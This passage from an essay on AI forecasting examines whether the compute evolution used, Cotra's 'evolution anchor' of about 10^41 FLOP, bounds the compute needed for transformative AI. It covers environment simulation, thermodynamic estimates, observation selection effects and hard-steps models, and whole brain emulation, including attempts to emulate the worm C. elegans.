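They call one the argument from evolutionary algorithms. A genetic algorithm is a program that keeps a population of candidate designs, scores each one, and builds the next generation from altered copies of the best. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

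- Evolution produced human intelligence.
- If evolution produced human intelligence, then producing it is not extraordinarily hard for an evolutionary process.
- Before long, people will have computers fast enough for genetic algorithms to repeat, within a human timescale, all the relevant selection in our evolutionary past.
- So before long, people will be able to evolve some of the things that evolution produced, including human-level intelligence.

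The argument from problem difficulty uses the same first two premises but doesn't rely on genetic algorithms. According to this argument, if blind evolution could solve a problem without extraordinary luck, the problem can't be extremely difficult for engineers, and they will probably solve it before long. Their method might be nothing like evolution.

Only the argument from evolutionary algorithms can be used to construct an upper bound, because it describes a procedure whose computation we can estimate. The argument from problem difficulty gives no quantity from which to project when the money will be available. It also requires an independent reason for optimism about engineers, and Shulman and Bostrom remark that someone with enough of that optimism doesn't need evolution in the argument.

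Both arguments fail if human evolution was a lucky accident, because a rerun of one planet's history would probably not produce intelligence. The calculations below assume that luck was not needed.

### Shulman and Bostrom's range

Engineers can skip most of what evolution did. They have electricity, for example, so they don't need to reinvent the chemistry that powers a cell. Shulman and Bostrom therefore begin their calculation with the first nervous systems, which appeared less than a billion years ago.

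They count neurons rather than animals, because scoring the candidates is usually the most expensive part of a genetic algorithm. To score a brain, the program has to let it develop, learn and act. The world has about 10^19 insects, and if each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, 10^5, the total would be 10^24. That is generous, since most small insects may have only a few thousand. A further factor of ten covers birds, mammals, small crustaceans and everything else, which gives 10^25 neurons. (Before farming, all the humans alive had fewer than 10^18 between them.)

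The total computation is then

$$\text{total FLOP} = N \times c \times T$$

where N is the number of neurons alive at once, c is the FLOP per second needed to simulate one neuron, and T is a billion years, or about 3×10^16 seconds. The cost c depends on how much of the neuron's workings the simulation reproduces. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, for instance, tracks the electrical currents across the cell's membrane, and multicompartment models do this separately for many parts of each cell. The table applies the range of costs to 10^25 neurons.

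| Neuron model | FLOP per second per neuron | Speed needed to finish in a year (FLOP per second) | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract model of whole groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 | 3×10^41 to 3×10^42 |
| Very simple single neuron | 1,000 | 10^37 | 3×10^44 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley | 1.2×10^6 | 10^40 | 4×10^47 |
| Multicompartment | 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 | 4×10^50 to 4×10^51 |

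The published range for a one-year run is 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP per second. The upper end matches the table, but the lower end is a thousand times too low. A figure of 10^31 would require simulating each neuron with only one operation every seventeen minutes. Perhaps the reduction of two or three orders of magnitude from using abstract models was subtracted twice.

The corrected figure also fits the paper's conclusion better. The fastest supercomputer at the time, Japan's K computer, ran at 10^16 FLOP per second, and ordinary computers had been getting ten times faster about every 6.7 years. A century at that pace would add fifteen orders of magnitude, reaching 10^31 FLOP per second. Shulman and Bostrom write that a century of such progress would not be enough, which is true if the required speed is the corrected 10^34.

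A longer run can perform the same total computation at a lower speed. A ten-year run needs a tenth of the speed of a one-year run, and both perform at least 3×10^41 FLOP.

### Where 10^41 comes from

Cotra made the same kind of estimate with smaller animals. She put the first neurons about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10^16 seconds. For the typical animal over that time she took something like a nematode, a tiny worm, and assumed that 10^21 of them were alive at any moment. One well-studied nematode, *C. elegans*, has about 7,500 synapses, so she allowed each worm 10^4 FLOP per second:

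$$10^{16} \times 10^{21} \times 10^{4} = 10^{41} \text{ FLOP}$$

Worms account for most of the computation because there are so many of them. Today's seven billion people, at 10^15 FLOP per second each, perform about 7×10^24 FLOP per second, a little less than the worms' 10^25. People were also absent for nearly all of evolutionary history.

The estimate depends much less on the choice of animal than on the compute needed to simulate each neuron. *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so Cotra's allowance comes to about 33 FLOP per second for each one. At that rate, simulating the 10^24 insect neurons would take 3×10^25 FLOP per second, only three times as much as the worms. But if a simulation had to use Hodgkin–Huxley neurons to evolve anything intelligent, Cotra's worms alone would require nearly 4×10^45 FLOP.

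It is reasonable to assume little computation per neuron if engineers only have to reproduce what a neuron computes, and not its chemistry. But 10^41 is then near the bottom of the corrected range, which makes it an odd choice for an upper bound.

Cotra treated the number as a rough estimate. She says she spent less time on this anchor than on any other, and her distribution around the median spans many orders of magnitude. Her report gives 10^41, both in the derivation and as the median. Scott Alexander misquotes it as 10^45 in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* and as 10^43 in an earlier passage reproduced on a page titled *Moore's Law*.

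### The missing world

The formula counts only the computation needed to simulate brains. Sempere objects that a neuron's activity depends on what the animal senses, so the computer has to simulate the animal's surroundings as well. To train AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, engineers had to simulate the board as well as run the network. Simulating a Go board takes almost no computation, but simulating a planet might take much more.

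Sempere compares the simulated world with the video game *Minecraft*, which needs a computer that can perform about 5×10^11 FLOP per second, and with a £1.2 billion supercomputer that runs at 6×10^16 FLOP per second to forecast the atmosphere alone. He doesn't claim to know where between these figures, or how far beyond them, the right simulated world would fall.

*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, by Ahuja and Schmidt, converts comparisons of this sort into totals. Running a computer that can play *Minecraft* for a billion years adds about 5×10^27 FLOP, and running the hardware of an older atmospheric model adds about 4×10^29, both negligible compared with 10^41.

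The conversion is too favourable to the anchor, since a single game of *Minecraft* would have to hold 10^21 worms. A better test is to give the world as much computation as the brains get, 10^25 FLOP for each simulated second, which would only double the total. The Earth's surface is about 5×10^14 square metres, so a plot ten metres square would get 2×10^12 FLOP per second, enough to run four games of *Minecraft*. That seems ample for an animal the size of a dog, but each worm's share would be only 10^4 FLOP per second, which would have to cover simulating how the worm pushes through wet soil and follows a chemical trail. If every worm needed its own game of *Minecraft*, the total would be about 5×10^48 FLOP.

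The obvious reply is that nobody would build such a world. Shulman and Bostrom think a test of competence could use far fewer operations than simulating an animal's brain for its whole life. Programs already learn in very abstract settings, such as games or symbolic mathematics. An environment designed to reward abstract reasoning might also work better than nature's, which rewards fast reflexes and sharp eyesight at least as much. (Robots could use the real world for free, but they would have to live in real time, and repeating the important steps might take them millions of years.)

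The reply is persuasive about the amount of computation needed, but nobody has yet shown how small the world can be. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about fifteen hours looking for a minimal environment and gave up. They couldn't say how detailed or how large it should be, or which other species could be left out. They also noticed that using a minimal world weakens the appeal of the evolution anchor, which is that it is based on what evolution in fact used, because the computation needed for a minimal world is a guess about what might have been enough.

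### From 10^40 to 10^60

Two other approaches try to count everything evolution did, including whatever the neuron count misses. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, started from energy. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information uses at least

$$E = kT \ln 2$$

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At the temperature of the Earth's surface this is about 3×10^-21 joules. Ahuja and Schmidt report Erdil's calculation, which takes the Earth's energy budget as 4×10^24 joules a year, enough for about 10^45 erasures. He then made three deductions: a factor of 100 to 1,000 because one FLOP takes many erasures, another of 10,000 to 100,000 because real systems work nowhere near the physical limit, and another of 100 to 1,000 because most of the energy has nothing to do with evolution. That leaves about 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 in a billion years. The ranges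 he gave would allow anything from 10^43 to 10^46.

Ahuja and Schmidt redid this calculation using the efficiency of the human body and the human brain instead of Landauer's limit. They reasonably argued that a joule used in a person does more computing than an average joule of sunlight. The spreadsheet, *Thermodynamic approaches to calculating the compute cost of evolution*, divides the available energy by the energy per FLOP. This gives upper limits of 2×10^40 FLOP using the body's efficiency and 6×10^40 using the brain's, slightly below Cotra's figure.

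The brain's efficiency can't explain the lower totals. A brain that runs on 20 watts and performs 10^15 FLOP per second uses 2×10^-14 joules per FLOP. At that rate, the Earth's whole energy budget for a billion years would power 2×10^47 FLOP. A total of 6×10^40 requires counting only about a three-millionth of that energy. Erdil's deductions imply an efficiency close to the brain's, but he reached 10^45 because he counted between a thousandth and a hundredth of the energy. The two results therefore differ because of a judgment about how much of the sunlight took part in evolution, which nobody knows how to measure.

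Ahuja and Schmidt acknowledge a problem with the method, which is that simulating a natural process can take more energy than the process itself. Water flows downhill without anyone calculating its path, but a computer simulating the flow spends energy on every step of the calculation. So even a perfect count of nature's computation would not give an upper bound on what a computer needs to imitate it.

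*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* goes much further, arguing that a true upper bound should include whole organisms and their surroundings, down to the molecules. Its reason is that natural selection acts on DNA, and a neuron's activity, like a heart's, affects evolution only by helping or harming the animal's chances of reproducing. The essay assumes 10^28 atoms per person, 10^10 people, a factor of 10^6 for other life and the environment, one operation per atom per second, and 10^16 seconds. It gives the total as 10^70 operations, but those factors multiply to 10^60.

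Such a simulation would take far more than 10^60 operations. That figure assumes one operation per atom per second, but chemists usually advance simulated molecules by about a millionth of a billionth of a second at a time, so it is too low by at least fifteen orders of magnitude. According to the essay, the figure is a significant underestimate, and people will probably never need that much computation. It is more useful as a warning that if the method is certain to work only because it copies nature faithfully, it will never be feasible.

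### How wasteful evolution was

Natural selection was a very inefficient way to produce intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom point out that it did not select for intelligence itself. A cleverer animal may need more food and take longer to grow up, and where most animals die young, an ability to learn has little time to become useful. Much of the selection was for other things, such as immune defences against evolving parasites. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and makes no use of the fact that two mutations tend to have similar effects. It gets stuck on designs that are better than similar designs but far from the best, where a human engineer would see the problem and change the test used for selection.

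Cotra adds that the number of worms depended on the food supply and was probably much larger than an efficient computation would use. Reproduction is also a noisy measure of how good a brain is, because an animal with a good brain can still die in a flood. An engineer could use smaller populations and score them with less noisy tests.

Shulman and Bostrom decline to estimate these savings. They write that, for all anyone knows, the savings could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude.

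Modern training methods avoid another kind of waste. If a network has a billion parameters, changing them one at a time to find which way to adjust each one takes a billion tests. Gradient descent, the standard training method, uses calculus to find all billion adjustments together, with only a few times the computation needed to run the network once. Natural selection gets much less information from each life, little more than how many offspring an animal left. Gradient descent's advantage is smaller when the score depends on a long chain of events in the outside world. Calculus can't work out how each adjustment would affect the score through those events, so the program must also learn by trial and error.

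Recent systems suggest how much computation might be saved. At Cotra's rate of 10^25 FLOP per second, the largest known training run used 5×10^26 FLOP, or less than a minute's worth of evolution. Evolution accomplishes nothing in that time, but a model trained with that much computation can write software. Cotra made the same comparison in 2020 with AlphaStar, which was trained with less than a second's worth, and took this as a sign that 10^41 FLOP is more than enough.

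The comparison favors the machines, because language models learn from text written by people and so benefit from the evolution that produced people. AlphaStar similarly benefited from records of human games. A fairer comparison would use a system that learned everything from scratch in a world without human data, and no such system has come close to general intelligence.

Critics have argued that the evolution anchor deserves less weight because evolution was wasteful. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, Marius Hobbhahn would cut its weight from Cotra's 10% to 3%. That makes sense if the anchor is a guess about how much computation people will actually use, but evolution's waste is not an objection to using the anchor as an upper bound.

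### Whether 10^41 FLOP is a bound

Because 10^41 is meant as an upper bound, counting wasted computation is harmless, but leaving out necessary computation could make the figure too low. In terms of computation alone, it seems more likely than not that removing the waste would save more than the omissions would add. For example, if simulating a world multiplied the computation by a thousand, and smaller populations and cleaner tests divided it by a million, 10^41 would still exceed the requirement by a factor of a thousand.

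But each reduction in computation also makes the simulation less like the process that is known to have worked. Evolution's success is evidence that a planet full of animals competing for hundreds of millions of years can produce intelligence. It is weaker evidence that a few million simulated creatures solving puzzles in a small virtual world would do the same, and they might never become more intelligent than an insect.

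The most serious gap in the calculation has no compute estimate. Ahuja and Schmidt summarize a review by Jennifer Lin, who lists what a rerun of evolution would need besides neurons: a rich environment, simulated bodies to connect the brains to it, and a space of possible brains to search. The bodies and environment look achievable to her, but the space of brains is harder. Evolution worked on genomes that could, through small changes, turn a worm's nervous system into a person's, and nobody knows how to write an artificial genome with that property. Brains have tangled wiring that runs in both directions and changes during life. If engineers chose too narrow a space, it might contain nothing intelligent, and no amount of computation would help, while a search through too broad a space might never end.

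The figure of 10^41 FLOP is a low estimate of one part of the computation needed to rerun evolution, a procedure that nobody can yet specify. The figure should therefore not be called an upper bound.

Cotra's own claim is easier to defend because it doesn't require rerunning evolution. She asks whether researchers with 2020 methods could train a transformative model if they had as much computation as evolution used. They might spend it on a network about a thousand times more computationally demanding than a brain, on far more data than current trends suggest, or on a model that grows during training. She put the chance that even this much computation would fall short at 10%. She thought 25% was also defensible, but couldn't see how anyone would defend 50%. Her estimate assumes that the necessary data and environments are available, so it doesn't account for Sempere's objection.

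Read in this way, 10^41 is a fairly plausible soft upper bound. Evolution supplies the large round number, but the support for it comes mainly from neural networks, which have learned to see, play games and write with far less computation than evolution spent on comparable skills. So the anchor gives sceptics about neural networks little new reason to change their minds, even though it seemed especially suited to them.

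The figure is an even weaker limit on the date. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* reports that Cotra's projections give the evolution anchor a 50% chance of being affordable only around 2090, after better algorithms have cut the computation needed by up to a factor of 100,000. Those cuts are essential because the full computation would take so much energy. According to *Thermodynamic Bound on Energy and Negentropy Costs of Inference* (2025), recent chips use about 10^-11 joules for a 32-bit operation, and a naive application of Landauer's principle gives a minimum of about 10^-19. On recent chips, 10^41 operations would take 10^30 joules, the Earth's entire energy budget for 250,000 years. At the theoretical minimum they would take 10^22 joules, about sixteen years of the world's current energy use.

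A literal rerun also couldn't finish in a year, however many chips it used, because each generation depends on the one before it. Fitting a billion years into one year leaves a trillionth of a second for every simulated millisecond, and a chip running at three billion cycles per second takes about 300 times as long to complete one cycle. If the simulation updated its neurons every simulated millisecond and needed only one cycle for each update, the run would take over 300 years. Engineers would have to shorten the history as well as speed it up, and they don't know which parts they could safely leave out.

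Shulman and Bostrom reached a similar conclusion in 2012. They found that the argument from evolutionary algorithms depends on gains from better search methods, perhaps as large as thirty orders of magnitude, which they had no way to estimate. Without such an estimate, they wrote, one must fall back on the argument from problem difficulty.

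## Whether human evolution was a lucky accident

The evolution anchor assumes that evolution didn't need extraordinary luck to produce intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom compare two scenarios. In one, brains can improve by small changes from the first nervous systems to human-level intelligence, and most planets with life eventually produce something like people. In the other, workable designs are so rare that only one in 10^1000 planets with life does. In both scenarios, every civilisation will find that evolution produced intelligent life on its planet, because nobody exists to study the planets where evolution failed. This bias in the evidence is called an observation selection effect.

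The evolution anchor's 10^41 FLOP is an estimate of the computation on a single planet, and that planet succeeded. If only a fraction p of such planets succeed, an engineer who reruns them until one does should expect to use

$$\frac{10^{41}}{p} \text{ FLOP}$$

If p is one in ten, this hardly matters. If p is one in a million, the compute required rises to 10^47, and in the second scenario it is 10^1041. Ignoring p would be like a lottery winner concluding that two dollars is enough to win because that is what they paid for the ticket.

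### Two rules for reasoning from one's own existence

Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this effect. According to the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers, such as all people or all intelligent beings. The self-indication assumption adds that your existence is evidence for hypotheses on which more observers are in your situation.

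Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000. You learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Under self-sampling alone, you were certain to be in one of those rooms given heads and had a 1% chance given tails, so the probability of heads rises to 100/101. Under self-indication, you begin by thinking tails is 100 times as likely as heads, because tails creates 100 times as many people. Learning that you are in one of the first ten rooms brings you back to even odds.

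Suppose the universe has 1,000 planets with life, and you start with even odds on whether intelligence is easy or hard to evolve. If it is easy, 500 of the planets have civilisations, and if it is hard, one does. Under self-sampling from civilisations, the odds stay even, because in either case every civilisation finds that intelligence evolved on its planet. Under self-indication, the odds become 500 to 1 in favour of easy evolution.

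With the original scenarios the factor is about 10^1000, which would overwhelm any evidence from biology. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that even if everything else made hard evolution a trillion trillion times as probable, someone who accepts self-indication should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that hard evolution is false. Many people find it unacceptable to learn so much about biology from the fact that they exist. The same rule also implies that anyone who gives any nonzero probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain of it. Shulman writes in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* that self-indication requires "much counterintuitive bullet-biting".

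The self-indication assumption doesn't quite remove the problem for the bound either. If advanced civilisations run simulations of people like us, the number of such people depends mostly on how much of the universe's computing material those civilisations control. A few civilisations per galaxy could use nearly all of it. Intelligence could then evolve some orders of magnitude less often than once per solar system without making observers like us much rarer.

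Under self-sampling, the evidence that matters is evidence observers were not bound to see. Shulman's example is sonar. People could have evolved on a planet without bats or dolphins, so finding sonar here is evidence that it isn't very hard to evolve.

### What the timing shows

Intelligence appeared late in the Earth's habitable lifetime. The planet is about 4.5 billion years old, and the brightening Sun will probably make it uninhabitable in a little over a billion more. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) traces the best-known argument from this lateness to the physicist Brandon Carter, who published it in 1983. Carter saw no reason why the time evolution typically needs to produce intelligence should match the time a star keeps a planet habitable. If evolution typically needed far less time, we would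 expect to find ourselves on a young planet. He concluded that it typically needs far more, and that observers exist only where it went unusually fast.

Carter proposed that evolution had to pass a small number of hard steps. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) defines a hard step as one that was "against the odds within the allowed time". The chance of completing n hard steps by time t grows roughly as t^n.

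The economist Robin Hanson illustrated the consequences with an example about picking locks. Someone has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and the locks would normally take between a hundredth of an hour and 100 hours each. If we hear only about the attempts that succeed, we will find that the three hardest locks all took about the same time, roughly a quarter or a third of an hour. A lock that normally took a million years would also appear to take about that long.

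Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, gives the average time of the m-th step, on planets that complete all n steps within a habitable period t_h, as

$$\langle t_m\rangle = \frac{m\,t_h}{n+1}$$

The steps tend to be evenly spaced, and the time left after the last one is about as long as the gaps between them. Humans appeared about 80% of the way through the Earth's habitable period, which fits four steps best. Carter estimated one or two steps because he expected the Earth to stay habitable for as long as the Sun burns steadily, about ten billion years in all.

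The chance that the last of n hard steps comes within the first 80% of the period is 0.8^n. This is 21% for seven steps, about 1% for twenty and two in ten billion for a hundred. The timing therefore rules out a history in which our ancestors went through hundreds of improbable improvements by luck. But it limits only the number of hard steps, because a step with a chance of one in 10^1000 would leave the same record as one with a chance of one in ten.

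The model also makes it unlikely that many hard steps fell close together. Suppose there were five, and the last was the appearance of humans. The other four could have fallen anywhere in the previous four billion years. The chance that at least one came after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, six million years ago, is about 0.6%. The chance is about 7% for the period since the first primates, and nearly half for the 600 million years since the first neurons, the period the evolution anchor covers.

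One kind of luck wouldn't show up in the timing of evolution. Suppose nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets, but the first design to appear takes over and usually can't develop into anything like a human brain. On the few planets that happened to get a good design, the timing would still look ordinary.

### Hard steps or slow oxygen

Mills and colleagues examine the five events most often proposed as hard steps: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, cells with nuclei, animals, and *Homo sapiens*. The gaps between them average 0.84 billion years, and the longest is only two or three times the shortest, so the record fits the hard-steps model. Mills and colleagues think it also fits another explanation, in which none of the five was improbable.

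The main reason to call these events improbable is that each seems to have happened only once. But other lineages may have done the same thing and died out. An amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired photosynthetic structures from bacteria about 100 million years ago, long after the ancestors of plants had done so separately. Biologists know of three such species, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If those amoebas had died out a billion years ago, nobody today would recognize them as a second case. An event can also seem unique because the first lineage to succeed filled the niche and kept later ones out.

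Conditions on Earth may have determined the spacing of the evolutionary steps. People can't live permanently in air with less than about 53 to 59% of today's oxygen level. The atmosphere reached that level reliably only about 400 million years ago, 91% of the way through the Earth's history so far.

Mills and colleagues don't claim to have refuted the hard-steps model. Watson, who defends it, accepts that slow changes to the planet caused long delays, and adds their total, Δ, to the formula for the last step:

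$$\langle t_n\rangle = \frac{n\,t_h+\Delta}{n+1}$$

With 1.5 billion years of delay, the best fit falls from four steps to between two and three. Watson still counts the origin of humans as one of the steps, because he sees no fundamental reason why a technological species couldn't have appeared at any time in the last 500 million years.

The reassessment is hard to use in defense of the evolution anchor because oxygen can explain why no species built a computer a billion years ago, but by Mills and colleagues' own figures the air had been suitable for 400 million years before one did. They reply that human-like intelligence may have evolved more than once, and that our species may have driven the others to extinction. Their main example is the Neanderthals, who were so closely related to us that they are hardly an independent case.

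Astronomers may settle part of this dispute by looking for oxygen on distant planets. Oxygen should be common if Mills and colleagues are right and very rare if Watson is, though neither result would reveal much about the evolution of brains.

### Octopuses, crows and elephants

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal with an extremely primitive nervous system that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large brains, good memories and the ability to use tools. Crows, whose ancestors separated from ours about 300 million years ago, and elephants, whose ancestors separated from ours about 100 million years ago, are also impressively intelligent. Shulman and Bostrom describe a crow named Betty who, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

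People would exist whether or not octopuses were clever, so the selection effect can't explain cases like theirs. These cases are good evidence that evolution didn't need extraordinary luck to produce learning, memory and tool use once simple nervous systems existed.

All these animals did inherit their neurons from the same ancestor, a worm that may have been lucky. Eyes evolved separately in many lineages, but they all rely on light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which the common ancestor already had. Similarly, some obscure feature of the worm's nervous system might have made large brains possible, and engineers who simulate neurons might leave it out. Octopus intelligence might also be a dead end, like chess programs, which beat every human player but are hard to extend to other work.

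### Between ape and human

Neither the timing of evolution nor the intelligence of other animals rules out a single hard step near the end, between an ape's abilities and a person's. No other living species has crossed that gap, but this is weaker evidence of a hard step than it seems. The first species to develop technology tends to occupy the niche and wipe out its competitors, so most civilisations would be alone even if the step were easy.

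The online essay *Computation complexity of AGI design* argues that human intelligence was hard to evolve. It divides that intelligence into an easy part, which natural selection can improve gradually, and a hard part, which is so complex that only luck could have found it. In its account, an ape-like ancestor got the hard part by chance, and selection then quickly adapted the rest of the brain to use it. The evidence for the hard part is an analogy with mathematical problems that become intractable as they grow. One commenter replied that such problems can be easy at the sizes that matter in practice, and the essay's author agreed that human-level AI might still be feasible. Another commenter pointed out that chimpanzees show self-awareness and some understanding of other minds, which would put the hard step earlier.

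Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, propose a more specific obstacle. They think the two hardest transitions were the genetic code and symbolic language, nearly the same pair that Carter suggested in 1983. A code and its interpreter are useless without each other, so they have to develop together, while errors and free-riders keep pulling the population away from a shared system. This is a plausible account of why language might be rare, but they offer it as a conjecture, and it doesn't give a probability for the bound's formula.

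### The size of the correction

Ahuja and Schmidt report an estimate by Ege Erdil that selection effects probably raise the evolution anchor by no more than six orders of magnitude, to 10^47 FLOP, and perhaps not at all. Erdil started from a model by Hanson in which a civilisation that expands through space arises on about one planet in 10^20, after roughly six hard steps. Taken directly, that would suggest a correction of twenty orders of magnitude.

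Erdil's figure is smaller because he also used John Schulman's point that one long computation is far more useful than many short ones run side by side. A planet that has passed one hard step keeps that progress until the next, whereas a new planet starts from nothing. With six hard steps, running one planet ten times as long makes success a million times as likely, so a run about 2,000 times as long makes up for a factor of 10^20. With three hard steps, the run has to be about five million times as long, which is close to Erdil's limit.

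This arithmetic assumes that the steps are about equally hard, which is the most favourable case. If a single step accounts for nearly all the improbability, the run has to be about 10^20 times as long, and we can't infer from the timing of evolution which case we are in. But a rerun that starts with neurons skips any earlier hard steps. If six equal steps share the improbability and only one of them came after the first neurons, the correction is about three orders of magnitude.

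Erdil's argument for no correction is less convincing. He reasoned that the abilities that matter for general intelligence appeared within the last ten million years, while evenly spaced hard steps would put the last one about 300 million years ago. But even spacing applies to the gaps between hard steps. If becoming human was the last hard step, it would be recent no matter how hard it was.

A correction of a few orders of magnitude seems the most reasonable guess, with a small chance that the right correction is so large that the bound becomes useless. The correction applies only to methods that start again from simple animals. Engineers who train a language model on human text, or who copy a human brain, get the result of any lucky step without repeating it.

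## Copying a human brain: whole brain emulation

Whole brain emulation means scanning a particular brain in enough detail for software to reproduce how that brain works. The method avoids the training computation that accounted for most of Cotra's estimates, because the brain has already done its learning.

The best-known plan, from Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), grew out of a workshop in Oxford. Technicians would chemically preserve a dead brain, cut it into extremely thin sections and photograph each one with an electron microscope. Software would line up the images, trace every neuron from one section to the next, find the synapses and identify the type of each cell. It would then estimate how each part behaves, including how strongly each synapse excites or inhibits the next neuron. Finally, a program would emulate the brain by updating the state of every part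 from moment to moment. The emulated brain would be connected to a simulated body in simulated surroundings, which would need little computing compared with the brain.

### Why it seemed to need no theory of intelligence

An old video game can run on a modern computer if somebody writes an emulator, a program that imitates the old machine's hardware. The programmer has to know what the old processor does with each instruction but doesn't need to know how the game works. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that a brain could be emulated in the same way. If scientists wrote a program from a complete list of a brain's parts and the local rules by which those parts affect one another, the program should think even if nobody understood how.

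Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, used this idea to argue that AI is coming. *Emulation Argument For Human-Level AI* sets out his reasoning in four steps:

- The human brain is a machine.
- People will be able to emulate this machine before long.
- If they emulate it, there will be AI.
- So there will be AI before long, unless something prevents it.

Some philosophers reject the first step because they think no computer could reproduce human thought. Others doubt that an emulation would be conscious, but this matters little for transformative AI, which only has to do the work. The date depends on the second step, and by "before long" Chalmers meant within centuries.

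The second step also depends on what the copy can leave out. Engineers can predict what a computer will calculate without following its individual electrons, because the electrical details don't affect the logic. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation. A turbulent fluid lacks it, because small eddies alter large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation would be infeasible unless the brain has scale separation at some practical level of detail. An essay in the magazine The New Atlantis objects that nobody can program a mind's physical basis into a computer before knowing which properties of the brain are irrelevant. Such knowledge is a kind of theory, although a much more modest one than a theory of intelligence.

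### How the level of detail moves the date

The roadmap lists eleven levels of detail. For most of them, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the speed and memory needed to emulate a human brain in real time, then projected when a million dollars would buy that speed. They used two price trends. Computing gets ten times cheaper every 3.7 years in the trend based on supercomputers, and every 6.4 years in the one based on ordinary computers.

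| What the model tracks | FLOP per second | Memory in terabytes | Year, faster trend | Year, slower trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 50 | 2008 | 2023 |
| Firing of individual neurons | 10^18 | 8,000 | 2019 | 2042 |
| Electrical state of each small part of a neuron | 10^22 | 10,000 | 2033 | 2068 |
| Also concentrations of small molecules | 10^25 | 10^6 | 2044 | 2087 |
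| Also proteins and gene activity | 10^26 | 10^7 | 2048 | 2093 |
| Also the states of protein complexes | 10^27 | 10^8 | 2052 | 2100 |
| Also where those complexes are in the cell | 10^30 | 10^9 | 2063 | 2119 |
| Single molecules | 10^43 | 3×10^14 | 2111 | 2201 |

Most people at the workshop expected the right level of detail to lie between the firing of individual neurons and the concentrations of small molecules. Those levels are seven orders of magnitude apart, so their dates differ by 25 years on the faster trend and 45 on the slower one. Two participants thought that a coarser model might be enough, and two thought that early emulations might have to include protein complexes. A billion-dollar budget would bring every date forward by 11 years on the faster trend and 19 on the slower one.

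(The figure for individual neurons seems to be ten times too low. The roadmap assumes 10^15 connections, ten operations for each and a thousand updates a second, which makes 10^19. The correction adds about four to six years.)

The years in the table also can't serve as upper bounds, because they are the earliest years in which the computing would be affordable, assuming someone already had a scan and knew how to interpret it. Sandberg and Bostrom knew that computing was the easy part to project, because a mass market pays for it. They wrote that large-scale scanning and inferring function from images were the hardest parts to forecast, since few researchers worked on them and they had little funding.

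Computing speed has roughly followed the slower trend, on which a billion dollars would buy 10^18 FLOP per second in about 2023. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) puts the supercomputer El Capitan at 1.74×10^18 and the typical cost of machines of its class at about $600 million. On the faster trend, a billion dollars would have bought 10^18 in 2008, when the record speed was 1.7×10^15.

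Memory has done worse. The roadmap projected that a million dollars would buy 8,000 terabytes by 2019, but all of El Capitan has only about 5,400 terabytes of fast memory. (Slower memory costs less.) Moving the data is harder still, because over two decades peak processing speed tripled every two years, while the rate at which chips exchange data grew only 1.4-fold every two years.

Even so, the largest computers could now run a simple model of a human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse neuron takes between 300,000 and 4 million FLOP per second. If human neurons need the same, simulating all 86 billion would take between 3×10^16 and 3×10^17 FLOP per second, and 1,000 to 3,000 terabytes of memory. The higher figure is far below the roadmap's 10^22 mainly because the model behind it divides each neuron into five parts instead of 10,000. That model also leaves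 out the lasting changes in synapses that store new memories, and an emulated scientist who couldn't form new memories would not automate much research.

### A worm with 300 neurons

In 1986, after 15 years of work, biologists published a wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans* that combined images of five animals. Schons estimates in *Building Brains on a Computer* that a single 1980s computer chip could run about 2,000 simple model neurons. Someone applying the emulation argument to worms could therefore have predicted a digital worm by about 1990. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom still saw no obstacle to trying to emulate an invertebrate.

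Nobody has yet emulated a whole brain, even a worm's. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, built a model worm that can crawl, but it had to borrow many electrical properties from other species. BAAIWorm, published in 2024, simulates 136 of a worm's neurons and a body with 96 muscles. The simulated worm moves in a realistic zigzag toward a chemical source. Its builders checked five neurons against electrical recordings, grouped the rest with similar cells, and adjusted the connections until the network's activity resembled that of real worms.

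This adjustment is necessary because a wiring diagram leaves out most of what a simulation needs. It shows where two neurons touch, but not how strongly one affects the other or how quickly the effect fades. In 2023 researchers stimulated neurons in the worm's head one at a time and measured how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often took different routes from those the diagram would predict, because neurons also release chemicals that act at a distance, outside the wiring. The worm's genes encode more than 300 of these chemicals, called neuropeptides, and according to Zanichelli and colleagues no simulation includes them.

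Recordings of living worms could supply the missing values, but the best recordings cover about half the neurons for a few minutes. Another group trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms instead of modeling the biology. The networks predicted activity about 20 steps ahead, or roughly 15 seconds. Predicting 180 steps ahead would require recordings from about 8,400 worms.

Schons argues that critics make too much of the worm. It bends and twists so quickly that software loses track of its neurons, and methods that work in other animals often fail in it. Fewer than 500 people worldwide also work directly on brain emulation, so the failure may reflect a lack of effort more than a barrier in principle. The failure still counts against using computing costs to set a date, since a date set that way for the worm would already be more than three decades too early.

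### What a wiring diagram can predict

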